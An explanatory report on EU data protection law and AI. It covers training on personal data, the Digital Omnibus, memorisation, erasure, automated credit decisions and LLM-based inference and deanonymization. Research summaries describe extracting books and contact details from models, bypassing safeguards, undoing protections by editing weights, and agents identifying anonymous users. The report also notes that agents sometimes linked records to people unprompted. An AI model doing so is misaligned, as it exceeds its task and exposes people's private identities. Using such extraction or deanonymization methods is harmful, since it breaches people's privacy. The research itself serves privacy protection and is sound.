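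The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October, and Reed Smith does not expect a final version before the end of the year. Meanwhile, developers have continued to train models on public web pages. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes a widening gap between the growing body of guidance and the near-total absence of formal enforcement. A court in Rome overturned the one final GDPR decision about the launch of ChatGPT, an Italian fine that partly concerned its training.

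### Delayed launches

Opponents of these rules say they keep AI products out of Europe. There is some evidence of delay, though most of the known delays were short. Google postponed the EU launch of Bard, its first chatbot, in June 2023 after the DPC said it had not received enough information. Google launched it there the following month. When Meta paused its training a year later, it said it would not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being because, without local data, it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant.

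Meta launched a limited version of its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, two months before it resumed training on European posts. The timing suggests that the pause in training delayed the assistant but did not prevent its launch, although the assistant may well have been worse without those posts. It is hard to separate the effect of privacy law from the effects of other EU rules or a company's own plans, and companies that want looser rules have a reason to blame regulators.

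Italy continues to ban DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The Cross-Border Data Forum says the ban effectively excluded the service from the Italian market because the company failed to engage with the GDPR's requirements. The power to impose such bans gives regulators some leverage over companies that want European customers. But Italians who wanted to use DeepSeek lost access to it, which is a drawback even if the ban was justified.

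### The proposed rule for AI training

The EU may soon write the legal ground for training AI into the GDPR. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Its Article 88c would have confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. In return, it would have given people an unconditional right to object and required companies to be more open about their use of data. A separate provision would have allowed for special category data that appear incidentally in training.

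Industry groups wanted legal certainty. EAIF (2026), an AI industry group, said Article 88c clarifies that AI development and operation may rely on legitimate interest. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026) welcomed the package as a first step but described it as largely an administrative clean-up. Barczentewicz, writing about comments submitted by the International Center for Law & Economics, said the AI provisions were needed to settle questions that the EDPB had deliberately left unresolved. He also argued that web-scale training makes some sensitive data effectively unavoidable, so legislators have to say what should happen to it.

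The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. Among other things, they wanted to delete a new power for the Commission to decide when coded data fall outside the GDPR. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, took that advice. In a note that cites the joint opinion, the Council presidency asks governments for their views on both AI provisions.

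EU governments turned against Article 88c in the spring. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they explicitly opposed it in a draft of 15 April. Barczentewicz found that by 21 May much of its wording survived only in a recital, which guides interpretation but does not bind like an article. Developers would therefore have lost their clearer legal ground. The drafters had also removed the unconditional right to object, which users were due to receive in exchange.

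Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and in September a leaked draft restored the rule as Article 88bis. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), by the education union federation ETUCE, urged governments to reject it. Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group noyb, warned of a data "land grab" in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

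Some governments had doubts too. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify any use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out AI in a law meant to apply equally to every technology. Some countries had pressed for a right to object, and the presidency added one. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but approved a text two weeks later.

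*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the approved Article 88bis, which allows companies to process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interest. Special category data may be present only as an incidental residue. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

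| Text | Legal ground for AI training | Right to object |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Legitimate interest, if the company passes the test | For reasons to do with the person's situation |
| Commission, November 2025 | Confirmed in Article 88c | Unconditional |
| Council draft, May 2026 | Mentioned only in a recital | As today |
| Council position, October 2026 | Confirmed in Article 88bis | As today, but for all AI processing |

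Developers have thus regained most of what the Commission offered them, but users have not regained the unconditional right to object. Cornelißen says the right to object in the Council's text would cover AI processing on any legal ground. That would extend the right slightly, since people can't normally object to processing based on, for example, a contract. noyb considers even this an empty gesture, arguing in *AI* (2026) that the safeguards the Council mentions would apply anyway.

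noyb's main charge is that Article 88bis would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. It fears that companies could use decades of old chats and posts, including those of people who were never their customers, for any project with an AI component. Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". Cornelißen disagrees about the legal effect, because the article refers to the GDPR's existing rule on legitimate interest and that rule includes the balancing test.

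Cornelißen's reading seems to fit the wording better, but noyb has a point about how the rule would work in practice. If legislators have named AI as a legitimate interest, a regulator will find it harder to refuse a developer at the balancing stage. The rule also covers operating AI, so both the company that trained a scoring model and a bank that uses it could cite the rule. But Meta was able to train on public posts under existing law, so for that use Article 88bis would mostly confirm what regulators already tolerate. It could matter more for material such as private messages, where the DPC has relied on existing law to refuse.

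The two sides also disagree about who would benefit. noyb thinks the rule would mainly help large American companies, because few European firms have as much data or money. Aura Salla, a conservative who co-leads the European Parliament's work on the package, thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. But she shares some of noyb's worry, and has suggested bringing European data into trade talks so that American companies at least have to pay for it. Not all businesses support the rule either. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish finance, 64% of whom opposed letting organisations develop and operate AI with personal data without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry, but the respondents would have to apply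 the rule.

Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that governments approved the package, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it. Germany wanted, among other things, a prior assessment of what the change to the cookie rules would do. Cornelißen adds that it thought trade secrets were too weakly protected. Germany did not vote against the package to defend stricter limits on training.

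Parliament has not yet adopted a position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) found that a joint committee draft in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights. But Salla wants what she calls a real deregulation agenda, while her Social Democratic co-leader, Marina Kaljurand, says she will accept no compromises on data protection. In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. They hope to have a position by February 2027, which Parliament needs before it can begin negotiating the final text with the Council.

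## Personal data that stays inside a trained model

The Council's version of the new rule on AI training would let a company keep sensitive data that it cannot delete, as long as the data stay out of the model's outputs. This assumes that a model can retain some of its training data even after its developer deletes the original files. Researchers disagree about how much personal data models retain, and lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR applies to a model that retains such data.

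### How a model memorises text

During training, a language model predicts the next token of each passage, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more probable. Most of these adjustments teach the model general patterns, such as grammar or the usual layout of a letter. But no general pattern predicts the digits of a particular phone number, so the model can only improve its prediction by encoding that number, which researchers call memorisation. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra et al., 2026) reports that memorisation increases with the size of the model and with the number of times a text appears in the training data. An engineer can't look up the number at a specific location in the model, as they could in a database.

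Researchers usually measure memorisation by taking 100 tokens of known training text, giving the model the first 50 and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Recovering training text from a model, by this or any other method, is called extraction. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some of which contained people's names and contact details.

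A match doesn't prove memorisation, because a good model can also guess predictable text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, correct for this by running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training. They score each passage by the probability that the model will generate it, then calculate

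p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of unseen passages. If only 4 of 999 unseen passages score as high as the one they are testing, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and predictability is an unlikely explanation.

The correction makes a large difference for short passages. In the team's test on ten-token endings from Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of those in its training data and 1.84% of those outside it. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore successful prediction.

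The team found the opposite problem with 50-token passages from books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was so unlikely to produce an unseen passage by chance that any probability above 10⁻²¹ indicated memorisation, and for some books 10⁻²⁷ was enough. A model can therefore memorise text that no realistic number of attempts would extract, so a failed extraction test doesn't prove that the text is absent.

### What researchers have extracted

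The longest extracted texts are books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Counting only long passages that matched almost word for word, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and the companies have since released newer models.

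Famous books are an extreme case. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found in *Memorization* that they could extract more of a book the more popular it was, probably because popular books appear more often in training data. The Harry Potter result shows that commercial models can retain long texts and that their safeguards can fail. It is much weaker evidence that a private person's address could be extracted if it appears on only one web page.

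Studies of personal data have used older, smaller models because researchers need to know exactly what was in the training data. For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. They then gave each model the text that came before each item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. It did best on email addresses, reproducing nearly 20% of them, compared with only about 3% of ordinary phone numbers.

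Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that such results mostly reflect guessing from clues in the prompt. If a prompt contains the name Anna Berg and her employer's web address, a model can work out her email address without having memorised it. The researchers tested multilingual models in 32 languages, and the largest reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Nearly all the successes came when the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When prompts contained fewer clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

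But models sometimes produce real addresses without any such hint. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-J-6B, another older model, received 5,000 prompts that named nobody. Its replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses from its training data, which included emails from the energy company Enron. Some of these addresses may also have been lucky guesses, because many companies build addresses from employees' names. Still, the three studies suggest that models memorise some contact details, and that simple counts of correct answers overstate how many.

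Models reproduce much less training data in ordinary use than in targeted tests. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, gave three open models everyday sentences and checked the replies against the models' full training data. At most 0.03% of the replies were at least 50 tokens long and copied entirely from the training data, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% in a targeted test where the researchers supplied the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much as in the targeted test, but mostly software licences, code and templates.

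### The case that regulators worry too much

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) argues that EU regulation wrongly treats publishing a model as comparable to publishing its training data. Someone who has only the model must attack it to learn anything about those data, and Domingo-Ferrer thinks most attacks would work poorly outside the laboratory.

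The most common attack is meant to reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. In Domingo-Ferrer's example, Alice wants to know whether a model was trained on data about her neighbour Neil. If the data cover only part of the population, a record that matches what she knows about Neil could belong to someone else of the same age and occupation. If they cover everyone, she already knows that Neil is included. She can learn his income only if all the people who match him have similar incomes. Domingo-Ferrer is also sceptical about attempts to reconstruct whole records. He compares guessing a record that contains at least 64 bits of information to guessing a random encryption key of that length, which is computationally infeasible.

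These arguments work well for tables of census or bank data but less well for language models, because the attacker doesn't have to try every possibility. Pythia's single most likely answer was correct for nearly a fifth of the email addresses. Alice may also be able to do harm without being certain. Domingo-Ferrer himself notes that if everyone in the training data has the same disease, learning that Neil is among them reveals his diagnosis. His argument is a good reason for regulators to ask for evidence of what an attacker could obtain from a particular model, but not to exempt models in general.

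### Whether a model is personal data

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB similarly rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous and told national authorities to examine each one. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person in the data, and authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

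Whether a model counts as anonymous can depend on who has access to it. A model that only a company's staff can use might qualify, but might not if anyone could download and probe it. A model designed to reproduce someone's voice from recordings of that person can never be anonymous. Developers have to document their safeguards and tests, and the EDPB points out that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the kinds of attack the test covered. This caution is justified, since Cooper and colleagues found that text can remain in a model even when nobody can extract it.

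The best-known opposing argument is in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI. The paper notes that a model breaks the name Mia Müller into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and learns only how likely one fragment is to follow another. The authority argues that these relationships reflect patterns in language and contain no information about a person called Mia Müller, so people can demand access, correction or deletion only for what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. It also argues that extracting training data takes disproportionate effort and might be illegal, so it should not count as a means someone is reasonably likely to use. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

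The argument about fragments would also exclude an ordinary letter stored on a computer, which is still personal data even though the numbers that encode it mean nothing individually. The argument about effort is stronger, because what matters is whether someone can recover the information. It may well be right for a phone number that appeared once in trillions of words of training data, but it is hard to accept for text that a commercial model produces on request.

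The Hamburg authority may have changed its mind. Pesch (2025), a legal scholar, reports that according to two independent sources, it explicitly abandoned its position at the Cologne court hearing on Meta's training. In July 2025, Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), stated that models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. California has gone further, and since January 2025 its privacy law has expressly covered personal information held in AI systems that can output it. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member who wrote one of the bills on the subject, calling it "fascinating" that anyone would deny that models store private data.

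Two courts have disagreed on a related question in copyright law, whether a trained model can be an infringing copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image model, was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. A week later a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters can be an infringing copy. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the Munich ruling was under appeal. Both courts may have been right on the facts, because the models were different. Neither court had to decide what counts as personal data.

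The EU's Court of Justice came closer to that question in September 2025, when it ruled that coded data can be personal data for an organisation able to identify the people concerned but not for one that can't. The ruling supports a middle position that VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, had proposed for language models. VISCHER compares the prompt to a key, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether its users in a particular setting are likely to enter a prompt that brings the data out.

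Whether a model contains personal data affects the legal duties of companies that use other developers' models. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that if a model does contain personal data, even downloading and storing it counts as processing. A hospital that installed such a model would need a legal ground for doing so, and the EDPB would expect it to check whether the developer had trained the model lawfully. If the model is anonymous and the hospital enters no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to the hospital's use of it, even if the developer broke the law in training it. Regulators could still penalise the developer.

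### Erasure and correction

Suppose a chatbot gives out a woman's home address, and the GDPR entitles her to have it erased. The most complete remedy is for the developer to delete every page containing the address from its training data and retrain the model. But the developer would have to find every copy, and retraining costs too much to be realistic for a single request. The developer is more likely to leave the pages out when it trains its next model, and the current one will retain the address for as long as people use it.

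Machine unlearning costs less than retraining because the developer adjusts the existing model to behave as if it had never seen the data. The developer must first decide what to remove. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) defines personal data in a model as any recoverable link between a person, a property and a value, in this case the woman, her address and the street where she lives. Deleting one sentence is not enough if the model can express the same link in other words.

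It is also hard to check whether unlearning has worked. The developer can show that the model no longer gives the address in tests, but someone else may find a prompt that still produces it. Ma and colleagues found that changing a tiny fraction of Llama 3.1's weights undid its protections against reproducing training text. This shows that a model's weights can still contain text the model has stopped producing, although those protections were not a form of unlearning.

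The quickest remedy is an output filter, which checks the chatbot's answers and blocks any that contain the address. The EDPB lists output filters among the measures that can reduce the risk to people, but acknowledges that such measures may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. A filter that blocks the woman's name to be safe will also block accurate answers about her and other people with the same name.

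None of this applies to a chatbot's memory feature, which saves notes from a user's earlier conversations. The company stores these notes outside the model, so KC and colleagues can easily imagine letting the user view and delete them. Deleting the notes does not necessarily remove anything from the model.

Correction is harder still when the model has invented the information. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure, and said OpenAI had told the person it could not correct the date. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had described as convicted of murdering his children. The story was false but included real details, such as his home town. Both complaints rely on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires personal data to be correct and, where necessary, up to date.

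Deleting training data may not help the Norwegian man, because the data may never have included an accusation that he committed murder. Unlearning could make this story less likely, but the model might generate another false one. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the accusation. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. A web search can correct the answer a user sees, but only when the system runs one, and it doesn't change the model.

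A developer can't avoid its legal duties by saying that correction is impossible. According to Bloomberg Tax, an EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) warns against making accuracy the only goal, because people may trust a chatbot more as it makes fewer mistakes and then miss the ones that remain. That is a good reason for chatbots to express uncertainty, but it does little to help people about whom a chatbot has already made false claims.

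### Orders to delete a model

The EDPB says that national authorities can also order a company to destroy the whole model if the company trained it on unlawfully processed data and deleting part of the data is not possible. The order must be proportionate, and an authority may consider whether retraining would be enough.

The best-known orders of this kind come from the FTC in the United States. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a bankrupt political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models built with its users' photos. A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the FTC obtained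 similar terms from Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, over customers' videos.

These orders take away what a company gained by breaking the law, which a fine may not do. They also remove everything the model learned from the data, if no copies survive. But the company also loses what the model learned from lawfully used data, and it may still have other products that it improved using the model.

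No regulator appears to have ordered the destruction of a frontier model, though some cases have come close. Italy's restrictions on ChatGPT applied only to the service. When Anthropic settled a copyright case with authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy its pirated copies of their books but kept its models.

Part of the explanation is that the FTC has no general privacy statute to enforce, so it relies mostly on laws against deception and unfair practices and on a statute protecting children's data. Everalbum had broken promises to its own users, but a developer that copies a stranger's blog has usually made no promises to the blogger.

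The other reasons are practical. Everalbum's models had one purpose and were built from one company's records, so the FTC could easily connect them to the violation. In a model trained on much of the web, the unlawful data may be a small part of the training data, and millions of people may use the model for unrelated work. Destroying it could waste a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. European authorities may consider financial feasibility and the amount of personal data involved, and both would give the developer a strong argument for a milder order. If the developer has published the weights, an order would not reach copies already downloaded by others. Deletion orders can therefore be a much more credible deterrent for an app company than for a frontier developer.

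### Differential privacy

It is better to prevent memorisation during training than to try to undo it afterwards. Differential privacy is a method of doing this with a mathematical guarantee. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, D and D′ two sets of training data that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

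Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 2, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from δ (delta), a small allowance for failure. Suppose a model trained without a man's medical record would have a 1% chance of stating that he has diabetes. Training on the record could raise that chance to at most about 7.4%, though the usual effect may be much smaller. Developers achieve the guarantee by limiting how much any one record can change the parameters and adding random noise to each adjustment.

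Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. The training guaranteed an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google found no detectable memorisation when it gave the model 50 tokens of training text and checked whether the model produced the next 50.

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), not to each person. If someone's address appears in three sequences, the effective ε for the three together is 6, and the maximum factor rises from 7.4 to about 403. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for a detail that appears once than for one that many websites repeat.

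The protection also made the model considerably worse. Google found that VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models of similar size from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored about 11%, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored about 40%. Domingo-Ferrer warns that meaningful levels of differential privacy can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and considers this loss too large if regulators have overestimated the risk. The loss may be justified for a hospital's model trained on patient records, but a company competing to build the most capable general-purpose model has little reason to accept it unless the law requires it to.

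The EDPB names differential privacy as a technique authorities should look for when a developer claims its model is anonymous. But the method limits only what a model learns from any one record, not the patterns it learns from many records together.

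## Inferences and automated decisions about people

A lender can assess an applicant using a model trained on many other people's records. The applicant may have told the lender nothing sensitive, and the model may not have memorised anything about anyone. The GDPR's main protection for her is Article 22, which restricts which decisions companies and public bodies can leave to computers.

### When Article 22 applies

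Suppose Lena asks a bank for a loan. A credit agency gives her a score of 41 out of 100, and the bank normally refuses anyone below 50. Last year 1,000 applicants scored below 50, and the bank refused 970 of them. A loan officer signs every refusal.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An online shop's choice of which shoes to show a customer would normally fall outside the rule.

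It is harder to say whether the bank's refusal is solely automated, because the bank can point to the loan officer. Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidance in 2018 that counts human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and really considers the case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app after its software flagged possible fraud. The court thought the human part in some of these decisions was little more than symbolic. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether Lena's loan officer is just as passive or examines each file and usually agrees with the score.

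If Article 22 applies, the decision is unlawful unless it falls under an exception, even if Lena hasn't objected. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on her explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let her ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. It faces further limits if the decision uses special category data, such as data about her health.

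### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused the woman in the SCHUFA case a loan after the agency gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase the data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

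If the court had accepted this argument, neither company would have owed her a proper explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed it made no decision, while the lender made the decision but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU held instead that calculating a score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores.

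Lena's bank refuses 97% of low scorers, so her score very probably counts as a decision by the agency. The loan officer's signature doesn't help the agency, because no human took part in calculating the score. The case would be less clear if the bank refused only 60% of low scorers, since the court set no threshold. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the effect of a score depends mainly on how lenders treat it. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another.

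The agency now needs an exception. Lena has not consented, so the agency would have to argue that the score is necessary for her loan contract or that national law authorises it. German law regulated the *use* of credit scores, but the referring court seriously doubted that this authorised calculating them. The CJEU left that court to decide whether an exception applied. Credit agencies can therefore continue scoring people, but they can no longer avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else.

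### The right to an explanation

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The agency behind the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to a better explanation, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough.

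In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't just hand over a formula or describe every step of the calculation. The court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For instance, the agency could tell Lena that she would have scored 53 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

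The agency also can't refuse outright by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

An explanation of this kind can expose mistakes. If Lena has in fact lived at her address for five years, she can prove it and ask for a new score. Stanford HAI's *Regulating AI Through Data Privacy* (2022) doubted that people without technical training would learn much from a model's internal reasoning, and favored telling them where the data came from and what it contained. The CJEU's suggestion largely avoids this problem, because Lena can understand the explanation without knowing any mathematics. But a model with hundreds of inputs allows many such explanations, and the agency can choose the least embarrassing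 one. The explanation also doesn't tell Lena whether her address should have counted against her.

### Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have weakened the rule. It recast Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and it let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lena can now argue that the bank didn't need automation because its loan officer could have assessed her properly, but the change would have defeated that argument. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general prohibition.

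The Council's first compromise draft, in February 2026, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White describes amendments on AI training, coded data and cookies in the position governments agreed in October, but none to Article 22. This suggests governments want to keep the present rule, though Parliament could still revive the Commission's version.

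Another part of the Commission's proposal could indirectly weaken the right to an explanation by letting companies refuse requests for access to data if they consider that people are abusing the right of access for purposes other than data protection. The explanation in the Austrian case depended on the right of access, and people often want their data for use in another dispute. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) gives the example of Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights as workers. It also cites a European Trade Union Institute study, which found that the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

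### California and Colorado

California based its rules on the GDPR. A 2020 ballot measure used the GDPR's language on automated decisions but, as Stanford HAI pointed out, left out the limit to decisions with significant effects. Read literally, the measure could have covered a car rental website that checks a driver's age.

The state's privacy agency fixed this by completing detailed rules in 2025. They cover the use of automated technology to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and give businesses already using it until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses must tell people in advance, explain the technology's logic on request and usually let them opt out, although a business can offer an appeal to a human instead. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision falls outside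 them if a human reviewer can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

Lena would gain little from these rules if she lived in California, because the state's privacy law largely exempts data covered by federal financial privacy and credit reporting statutes. But federal lending law would entitle her to the specific reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a computer made it. Americans have had this right since the 1970s, and it resembles the one the CJEU secured for Europeans in 2025. Because the American right comes from lending law, it supports the case for use-focused rules more than the case for privacy law.

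Colorado's AI law, as the legislature passed it in 2024, was broader than California's rules. It covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, so it would still have applied if the bank had added a competent loan officer. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A rejected applicant could learn the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators then postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it, and President Trump criticised it in an executive order in December 2025. The law is therefore useful for comparing legal designs, but it has no long record of results.

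### Sensitive facts from harmless data

All these rules depend on someone making a decision. A model can infer that Lena is ill long before any decision, and she may never find out. The GDPR covers many such inferences. The CJEU treats data that a company generates about a person as personal data, and in 2022 it held that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation is special category data. But companies and regulators can't easily remove the revealing details in advance, because those details often look harmless.

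In an early demonstration, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine language models could infer eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth, from the comments of 520 Reddit profiles. The best results were about 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three guesses. GPT-4 inferred that one person lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there. The models cost about 1/100 as much as human readers and took about 1/240 of the time. Commercial anonymisation tools did not prevent the guesses. The researchers established the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, so the scores measure agreement with careful human readers, not with verified facts.

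*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by starting with known facts. The researchers took 240 profiles from an American health survey and had one model play each person in a conversation with a chatbot about their mental health. They instructed the model to keep personal information private by default. Another model then read the conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes. It recovered only 33% to 41% of each profile, but 76.5% of its first guesses were right, and 94.3% were right within three guesses.

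All but one of the conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, unsurprisingly given their subject. More worryingly, long conversations and very distressed users did not account for most of the exposure. Simulated users may, however, be easier to draw inferences about than real ones, because one model wrote the clues that another interpreted.

People can also reveal political opinions, which are special category data, while discussing something else. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models reliably inferred people's political alignment from posts that were not explicitly political. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers combined predictions from many posts by the same person. A rule against collecting political opinions would not obviously stop a company from collecting any of those posts.

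### Identifying anonymous accounts

Lena could try to protect herself by posting under a false name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The study removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

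Another experiment was closer to what Lena's bank might do, because it began with a known person and looked for that person's anonymous account. The researchers compared 987 LinkedIn profiles with about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the system so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method that compared listed attributes such as employers and cities found 0.1%.

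Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to identify than most, since they had been willing to link their accounts in public. The system did much worse when it had only film discussions to work with, matching 2.8% of Reddit users across different film forums at the same 99% standard. It did better with people who had discussed more of the same films, so people who post a lot are at greater risk than those who rarely post.

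Agents can also identify people in supposedly anonymous datasets. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a well-known set of Netflix film ratings that earlier researchers had matched to named people. With the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for the older method. In other tests, agents sometimes linked records to a person without being asked.

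The most detailed evidence on defences comes from *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026). Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, then asked models to name the person behind each. The five best set-ups succeeded for 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. When the researchers hid all the names in a sample of interviews that models could identify, at least one model still succeeded in 85.3% of them. They verified matches for a much smaller share of real interviews, 43 (3.4%) of 1,250 anonymised interviews published by Anthropic, though they had no list of the true identities and may have missed some.

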